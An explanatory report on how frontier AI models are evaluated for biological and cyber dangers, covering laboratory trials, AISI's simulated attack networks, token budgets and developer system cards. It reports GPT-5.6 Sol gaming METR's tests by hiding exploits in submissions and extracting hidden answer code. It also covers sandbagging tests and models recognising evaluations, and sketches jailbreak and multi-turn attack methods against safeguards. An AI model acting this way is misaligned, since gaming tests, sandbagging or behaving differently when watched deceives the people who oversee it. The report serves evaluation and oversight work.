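AI may also help more with work done on a computer than with work done by hand. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes this by comparing the laboratory trial with a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. In that study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

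The models' age also matters when interpreting the laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. According to Transformer, AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This is consistent with the trial, in which some novices succeeded with AI and some without it.

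Finally, the trial was easier than a real attempt. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to combine them into one continuous project. Even a clear improvement in the trial would not have shown that a novice with AI could make a virus.

### Short hacking tasks and a simulated network

AISI's short cyber tasks mostly test one skill at a time, such as finding a flaw in a web application. Its longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

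In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level short tasks. It was also the first model to complete the simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came soon afterwards, scored 71.4% on the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That gap is within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also completed the simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so for these two models the short tasks were a good guide to performance on the simulated attack.

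A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to establish that it was better than GPT-5.5. If two equally capable models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the split would be six to three or more uneven about 37% of the time. However, the newer version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete, and this is further evidence of improvement.

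The clearest mismatch between results on short tasks and in the simulated network involves two Chinese open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks at all four levels of difficulty. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, getting only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but got less far in the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI doesn't count among the leading cyber models of its time.

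AISI treats these network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks, compared with many short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. If the problem is planning, adding more short tasks wouldn't reveal it. In AISI's biology tests, models similarly could find the parts of a genetic design but struggled to put them together in the right order.

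Staging is also weak where it relies on human judgements of difficulty. Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 14% of the challenges predicted to be easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. If evaluators had saved the hard challenges for models that did well on the easy ones, they might never have given them to Sol.

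### When every model passes the screen

A test is saturated when most new models score near the maximum. If evaluators do further testing on every model above a fixed score, they will end up testing nearly all new models, and the screen will save little money. Saturation is more dangerous when evaluators compare a new model with an older one. The new model can't score much higher even if it is more capable, so they may conclude that it isn't and stop testing.

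Irregular's results for the two OpenAI models show how much a comparison on saturated tests can hide:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

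On the network tasks, no model could have beaten Sol by more than six points, yet Astra's success rate on the long scenarios was more than double Sol's. On the tasks for evading detection, both models had plenty of room to improve, so the small gap between them needs a different explanation. Perhaps Astra was no better at that skill. Someone who looked only at one of these two sets of short tasks would have expected a small difference between the models.

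AISI's own short tasks have the same problem. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even though AISI limited how much computing the models could use. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the models can handle. The limit keeps scores comparable between models but makes them a poor basis for reassurance, since a real attacker could use more computing.

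The simulated network stayed difficult for models only a little longer. A few months after Mythos Preview first completed it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of it, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI had meanwhile been building harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has much stronger security and no planted route for an attacker.

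Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The 32-step network could not have shown a large difference between the models, because Sol already scored close to the maximum on it. Zero Energy may not stay useful for long either. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that it took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

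Even this result is an imperfect measure of danger. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, and the network had no human defenders. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

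These tests are also cheaper to repeat than the biology trial. Building a network is expensive, but the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, and a full-length run on the 32-step network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. Once a network exists, evaluators have little reason to use short tasks to decide which models attempt it. A laboratory trial needs new participants and weeks of supervised work each time, so evaluators still need a way to choose which models to test in one.

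That is a problem because the written biology tests have saturated too. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, while human experts with internet access scored 79%, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that companies had been implicitly relying on low scores to justify their safety claims. High scores remove that justification but don't show that a model is dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined eight developers and found that all the publicly described biology benchmarks in their latest reports had saturated rapidly, including those meant to measure practical laboratory skills.

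### False alarms

There is reasonable evidence that high scores on cheap tests can overstate danger. The models in Hong's trial did well on written virology questions, but any help they gave novices in the laboratory was too small for the trial to detect. GLM-5.2 looked as capable as Opus 4.6 until it had to sustain a long attack.

The virology scores probably overstated the danger from a novice working alone with mid-2025 models. They may not have overstated the danger from experts, whom the trial left out. The trial also had low statistical power, so it could have missed a moderate benefit to novices.

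Scores can be too high for reasons unrelated to the threat. The answers may have leaked into a model's training data, as SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* points out. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer without doing the task, evaluators may credit it with a skill it doesn't have, although breaking out of a test environment to get the answer can itself be a dangerous skill.

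None of this is enough to calculate a false-alarm rate. Participants in the laboratory trial could switch between models, and the trial produced one result for the whole group of models, so it can't show how much help corresponds to a given score on the written test.

### Misses

The studies are much less informative about models that score low but are dangerous anyway. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on written tests. This was a sensible way to find out whether the best models were dangerous, but it meant the trial could not reveal a dangerous model with low scores. A model that can't answer basic virology questions seems unlikely to be a good laboratory coach. The greater worry is a model that could answer them but doesn't, either because the evaluators prompted it badly or because it is sandbagging.

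The cyber results do show that evaluators could miss a dangerous model when they compare new models with old ones. Suppose a developer had already judged GLM-5.2 safe without safeguards, and then compared Opus 4.6 with it on AISI's short tasks. The scores would be about equal, so under a plan like the Frontier Model Forum's the developer could stop testing. Yet Opus 4.6 gets further through the simulated attack, so the short tasks would have understated its danger relative to GLM-5.2.

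With a fixed cut-off, there is no comparable example among these models, since none of them did badly on the short tasks and then completed the network. That is only mildly reassuring, because nearly all of them were at or near the frontier and did well on the short tasks. AISI ran two weaker models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, through the 32-step network ten times each, but with at most 10 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run. The newest models had 100 million and were still making progress as they approached that limit. The two weaker models were the most likely to reveal a miss, and giving them 100 million tokens as well would be cheap, since a full-length run with a much stronger model costs about $85.

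## Experiments on how testing effort changes the result

The smaller token budget that AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 matters because evaluators can cause a model to fail a test by stopping it too soon. They therefore need to know how much a low score depends on the effort they put in.

### Larger token budgets

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance in AISI's simulated network by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

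*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is an AISI-led study that reuses data from the simulated network. It counts every token the tested model reads, writes or produces while reasoning. An agent usually rereads its earlier work each time it acts, so it can use millions of tokens while writing far fewer. When the record of this work grows too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary, which is called compaction.

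AISI scores each attempt at the network by how many of the 32 steps the model completes. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 59% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. A relative increase is much more likely, because 59 percentage points would be about 19 extra steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged only 16 steps in total with 100 million tokens. For a model that ends up averaging 16 steps, a relative increase of 59% would mean it started at about 10.

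AISI and Irregular found a similar effect on individual hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. A run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, but the expense adds up because evaluators run many tasks several times each.

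Extra tokens help more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and let them submit repeated answers. The table shows the average gain from the usual budget, or from the top of the range where the usual budget is a range, to the larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
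|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. TerminalBench's gain was small partly because its token budget increased only slightly, since all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a budget 600 times larger had almost no effect on the results.

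The likely reason is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an exploit. This makes a small token budget riskier for a hacking test than for a medical quiz. Dangerous biology may fall in between, because a model can check some computer-based work immediately but can't find out whether a cell culture will grow.

### Long tasks and new models

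A low budget also affects some tasks and models more than others. To measure this, AISI uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Evaluators give a model many tasks with known or estimated human times, fit a curve that relates success to length, and find where the curve crosses the chosen probability. METR usually reports the 50% horizon, and AISI's cyber estimates use 80%.

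AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a human would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best current models, AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure probably relies on extrapolation, since AISI had earlier said its longest cyber task was 12 hours long, but the direction of the change is clear.

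Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do. AISI found that the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluation plan that begins by comparing a new model with its predecessor may therefore miss most of the improvement if both models get a small budget.

Evaluators can't always solve this by replacing one long run with several short ones. No model that AISI tested completed the simulated network with less than 30 million tokens. Some models can complete it in a single attempt of 100 million tokens, but ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed. But on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short attempts did much better than one long attempt with the same total budget, if any correct answer counted as a success.

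On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 percentage points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 when they didn't. Giving this feedback is realistic in a hacking test, because an attacker can often see whether an exploit worked. It would be less realistic in a test of advice that a novice can't check.

### What the evaluators want to claim

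The right amount of effort depends on what the evaluators want to conclude. OpenAI distinguishes claims about the most a model can do, about how it compares with other models, and about how well its safeguards work.

For a claim about maximum capability, evaluators should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably have, including the harness, tools and budget. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, so testing without compaction would have understated its ability. If a model's score is still rising at the most effort evaluators can apply, OpenAI wants them to report it as a lower bound. Such a test needs extensive effort, even if it covers only one model.

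To compare models, evaluators need to use the same tasks, scoring and budget for each one. They can use one harness or a fixed set chosen beforehand. To keep the budget equal, AISI caps its short cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens each. McFadyen and colleagues would instead compare models across a wide range of budgets, which costs more but shows whether the gap between models grows with the budget.

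To test a claim about safeguards, evaluators leave the safeguards on and choose an attacker to test them against. In AISI's testing of GPT-5.5, expert red teamers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypassed the safeguards for all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the method automatically throughout long interactions. Only typing in harmful requests would have tested the safeguards against a much weaker attacker. However, OpenAI warns that giving the red team far more resources than a real attacker would have can overstate the risk.

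Suppose a developer tests a new model and its predecessor with 2.5 million tokens each and the normal safeguards, and both models get the same score. This supports the claim that the models perform alike under those conditions. It doesn't rule out a dangerous capability, because the new model might do much better with more tokens or without refusals. It also doesn't show that the safeguards are strong, because nobody tried to break them.

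OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run its models through Codex at least once, rather than rely only on a stripped-down setup. That is a sensible minimum, but a developer has an interest in the result, so evaluators should also try methods the developer didn't suggest.

### Successes that break the rules

More effort can also produce a score that is too high. A model that makes many attempts has more chances to find a flaw in the test and get credit without doing the task, which evaluators call reward hacking. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's successes in METR's evaluation initially implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of those successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR allowed for this.

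The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In some tasks, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

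| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures probably understates Sol's ability, since Sol might have been able to solve those tasks without cheating. Leaving them out avoids assuming that it couldn't, but removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do.

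METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

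In a staged evaluation, an evaluator who raises the budget also has to pay people to examine the successes. Repeated submissions raised scores in the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, and Sol also used them to obtain information about the hidden tests. If the only result had come from an automated grader, an evaluator might have launched a costly assessment because of a 270-hour estimate, or dismissed the whole result after finding the first case of cheating.

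### When a model recognises the test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform. According to OpenAI, Apollo led the model to understand that high scores might cause its developer to remove the capability or block the model's release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another sandbagging task.

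Apollo then examined the model's written reasoning. In 52% of the samples from the sandbagging tests and 0% of the comparison samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

This makes the result less reassuring but doesn't overturn it. When GPT-5.5 recognised the test, its honest answers may show only how it behaves when it thinks someone is checking for sandbagging. But its scores were so close to 100% that it must also have answered correctly in nearly all the samples where it showed no sign of recognising the test. Those samples are better evidence, if the model's written reasoning reveals when it has recognised a test.

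Models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, according to Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also acknowledges that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

If a model recognises a test and fails it, evaluators have to consider whether it deliberately underperformed. A larger token budget won't settle the question, because a sandbagging model can underperform for 100 million tokens as easily as for 10 million. Evaluators would do better to make the test more realistic, read the model's reasoning, or fine-tune the model to perform the task.

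### Longer conversations

Effort also includes how long evaluators keep talking to a model. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives recommendations mostly about testing a model's willingness to cause or contribute to harm. It explicitly separates this from measuring specific capabilities, so the recommendations apply most directly to claims about safeguards.

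Anthropic objects to single-prompt tests because people can obtain harmful information by escalating gradually. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes a passage saying that a model that responds well to the first message "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes one of the company's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation suggests that the user is looking for vulnerable people to exploit.

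Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and adapt to each answer. The tested model fails the conversation if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. Evaluators have to choose the maximum number of turns and the simulated user's goal, persistence and skill.

The number of turns affects the score even if the user never escalates. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of responding badly to each message, independently of the others. It would fail 2% of single-prompt tests but about 33% of 20-message conversations (1 − 0.98²⁰). A higher failure rate in longer tests therefore isn't enough to show that persuasion made the model more likely to respond badly. To show that, evaluators would have to compare the later replies with replies to the same requests made at the start.

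Conversation length affects models differently, so evaluators can't simply adjust single-prompt scores for it. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models and got different rankings from single prompts and long conversations. Many models did much worse when the attacker could adapt, but some did better. A developer that used single prompts to decide which models needed red teaming could therefore choose the wrong ones.

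### Three rules for when to stop

Evaluators can't increase the budget forever, so they need a rule for how much effort to put into each attempt, separate from the statistical rules for how many attempts to make. They could stop adding effort when it no longer helps, when they have matched what the assumed attacker could spend, or when further spending raises the cost of each success. AISI's simulated network shows where each approach works and fails.

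**Flat returns.** McFadyen and colleagues measure how much the score rises between half the maximum budget and the full budget, then express this as a rate per tenfold increase:

rate = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

They describe the remaining growth as weak if the rate is below 1 percentage point. This is a demanding standard for the simulated network. With five runs per model, one extra step in one run raises the average score by 0.625 points (100 ÷ 32 ÷ 5), which puts the rate at about 2.1. A model's growth therefore counts as weak only if it makes no further progress in any run between 50 million and 100 million tokens.

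Two of the five models met this standard, apparently for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early, while the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the attack. The other three were still improving, so under this standard AISI would have had to continue past 100 million tokens.

The rule can also stop a test much too early if evaluators measure the wrong thing. No model completed the whole attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who counted only complete attacks would have seen the completion rate stay at zero between 10 million and 20 million tokens and stopped. Counting completed steps avoids this mistake. Even then, a flat curve applies only to the harness the evaluators used, and a stuck model may need a better tool instead of more tokens.

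A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so 10 million tokens would cost roughly $8.50. Hardly any plausible attacker would give up after spending that little. Judged by what an attacker would spend, the 10-million-token budget was clearly too small, whatever the shape of the curve.

It is harder to say whether 100 million tokens was enough. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 118 runs of that size, or a single run of nearly 12 billion tokens. Evaluators can use the success rate they observed to estimate the chance of at least one success in 118 runs, but they have no data on the single long run. The long run might achieve nothing more, but AISI cites a software test in which a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models couldn't. The rule also needs regular updating, because the same attacker can buy more tokens as they get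 cheaper.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI expects this figure to be high at small budgets, where models rarely succeed, then to fall as the budget grows, and then to rise again as evaluators spend money on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the budget at which cost per success is lowest.

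In the simulated network, no attempt succeeds below 30 million tokens, so the cost per complete attack is infinite up to that point, and an evaluator following this rule would know not to stop at 10 million. If a model completes 3 of 10 attempts and each attempt costs at most $85, a success costs at most about $283, which helps evaluators judge how many attackers could afford one. But if a model never completes the attack, the cost is infinite at every budget, so the rule gives no stopping point.

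Another difficulty is that the successes that need the fewest tokens may not be the most dangerous. For example, a model might be able to solve eight of ten tasks with 5 million tokens each and the other two with 50 million each. With a limit of 5 million per task, the evaluators use 50 million tokens and get eight successes, or 6.25 million per success. With a limit of 50 million, they use 140 million and get ten, or 14 million per success. The lower limit uses fewer tokens per success but misses the two hardest tasks, which may be the ones that would worry a government or a developer.

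Cost per success is more useful for judging how serious a capability is than for deciding that a model lacks one. To rule a capability out, evaluators could test up to the attacker's budget and check whether the model's performance is still improving at that point. If it is, a somewhat richer attacker might succeed, and the safety margin has to allow for that. Evaluators who can't afford to test at that budget have to extrapolate from cheaper runs, and AISI is still developing methods for doing so.

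## Case reports on how testing widened for particular models

Developers' system cards describe how individual models were tested. They mostly list tests by subject, not by date, so readers often have to infer the order of events. But the cards do show what evaluators did when a score was close to a limit. In each case below, the developer restricted the model, usually without having established that it was dangerous.

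### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All its earlier models had the baseline ASL-2 safeguards. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It needed ASL-4 if it could substantially help a state programme, for example by designing a novel weapon.

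Anthropic explains in the system card for the two models that it designed most of its tests to rule out a capability. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold is harder and typically requires a trial with human participants. Evaluators tested snapshots from throughout training, including low-refusal versions, and gave the decision-makers the highest score any snapshot reached.

Anthropic already had reason to look closely at biology because the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had improved in every area of concern and had given participants some help in trials that stood in for weapons work. The quicker tests of Opus 4 were mostly inconclusive. It beat the expert average on a set of virology questions, but so had Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic considered that test saturated. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic thought the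 human grading made those scores unreliable.

Longer tests showed clearer differences between the models. In two virology tasks, the model worked as an agent, designing genetic sequences and laboratory protocols. Anthropic also ran a planning trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards.

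| Test | Anthropic's limits | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 is a concern | 17 | 17 |
| Virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Planning trial, score relative to internet-only group | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |

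Anthropic used judgment in applying these limits. In the planning trial, Opus 4's result of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit of 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3. On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the level for ruling in ASL-3, yet Anthropic didn't conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic was right not to rely on the 2.53 ratio. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. If the true averages were at opposite ends of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The trial also had little chance of proving that a model was dangerous, because no model could have reached the fivefold mark. With the internet-only group at 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high.

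Anthropic was less cautious with Sonnet 4. Both of the model's virology scores fell in the middle range, where Anthropic's own rule called for more evaluation. The planning trial provided some, but it used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final model. Anthropic planned further tests but released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 without waiting for them, because it didn't expect them to change the decision.

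The consultancy Deloitte also spent three days red teaming the models. Its biosecurity specialists found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but they found critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the planning trial had also made critical errors. For ASL-4, Anthropic added tests of more creative biology and another round of expert red teaming. Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on the automated part of this testing, and Anthropic ruled out ASL-4.

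Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a provisional measure. When it announced the safeguards, it wrote that it would keep testing the model and might remove them if the model turned out not to need them.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. Its results on automated biology tests barely differed from earlier models'. According to OpenAI's system card, it did no better than its predecessors on virology troubleshooting. It had the best score at correcting laboratory protocols, but still fell below the median expert's 42%. A developer that looked only for a jump in benchmark scores might have stopped testing at that point.

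But most of these tests were poorly suited to measuring ChatGPT agent's new ability to search many sources and combine what it found. Eight members of SecureBio's AI group tested this by hand, choosing questions that OpenAI's o3 model usually got wrong. On 15 hard virology questions, the agent failed just as o3 had. On ten others that depended on a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

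SecureBio's testing also shows how easily a result can mislead. Partway through, the agent apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. Someone who saw only those scores would have concluded that the newer system was weaker.

OpenAI then had two SecureBio virologists red team the agent for about 10 hours and seven other experts spend three to five hours each with a low-refusal version. The seven rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

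None of this established that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is OpenAI's threshold for High. OpenAI still treated the agent as High because its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model across even if none looked important alone. This approach addresses the weakness of a trigger that compares each model only with its immediate predecessor.

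Most of the remaining effort went into the safeguards, since OpenAI now had to show that they worked. Sixteen red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety looked for ways around them. FAR.AI, an outside research group, spent 40 hours testing them over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI reports that it patched all seven.

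OpenAI also gave people without a biology background two one-hour quizzes on producing either anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. They had ordinary search tools for both quizzes and the agent for one of them. The average score on abrin was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it, and the average on anthrax was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it.

OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect was larger than 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large difference, and got *p*-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. A non-significant result often means only that a study was too small, but these values are high enough to be evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6. Testing for that directly would give *p*-values of roughly 0.05 and 0.01. So the agent probably didn't help these people very much. However, they used the product with its safeguards on, so the quizzes don't measure how much the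 model would help without them.

### From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it placed the model below the High threshold for cybersecurity but predicted that its models would soon cross that threshold, as they later did.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists three skills that OpenAI, drawing on past cyber incidents, considered necessary for severe attacks: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI assigned a benchmark and a "canary" threshold to each skill. Passing all three was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model to pass them all.

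The following table compares it with the previous Codex model. The last three rows are from tests by Irregular.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench: flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's simulated network scenarios | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Attacking a simulated network | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 52% | 53% |

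OpenAI's third benchmark, a set of professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, showed no change from GPT-5.2-Codex.

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough, and CVE-Bench was the benchmark for consistency. OpenAI ran its 34 challenges three times each, so the difference between 87% and 90% is about three attempts out of 102. If the classification changed because of CVE-Bench, it changed on very little evidence. The simulated networks showed a much clearer improvement, although OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded in any of 16 trials. Under that rule, a model that succeeds in only 5% of trials would pass about 56% of scenarios (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The rule suits a screening test, where a false alarm is better than a miss.

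Irregular's results were mixed. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3-Codex on the network and exploitation tasks, though Irregular had tested the older models with a different harness. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in a separate test of long, multi-stage attacks. OpenAI applied the High safeguards because it couldn't rule High out, though it could have used these results to justify keeping the model below High or ordered more tests.

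Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's "first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The system card makes a weaker claim, that OpenAI had no definitive evidence the model had reached that threshold.

Seven months later, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, this time with direct evidence. It had announced on 7 August, 25 days before reaching that conclusion, that preliminary results didn't let it rule out Critical. At the time of the announcement, it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and its other earlier models no higher than High.

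OpenAI describes some of the extra testing of Astra, which had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known vulnerabilities. Evaluators worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so they built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far fewer tokens. It also used two previously unreported flaws, which it can't have memorised from a published solution.

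Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it went from opening a file to running commands on the host computer, and in the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra could do the tested tasks. It doesn't quite match the definition of Critical, which refers to "many" hardened systems, because the announcement gives one browser and one operating system as examples. OpenAI may have had other results it didn't publish. Either way, waiting for more examples would have made little sense when the model had already broken into two hardened systems.

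Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and held back some larger training runs for future versions. It restarted one of these runs on 28 August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra with stronger protections on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the models around it

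Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is one of the models Anthropic has judged to reach CB-1 but not CB-2. The company's documents on related models show how hard it has become to judge that a model does not reach CB-2.

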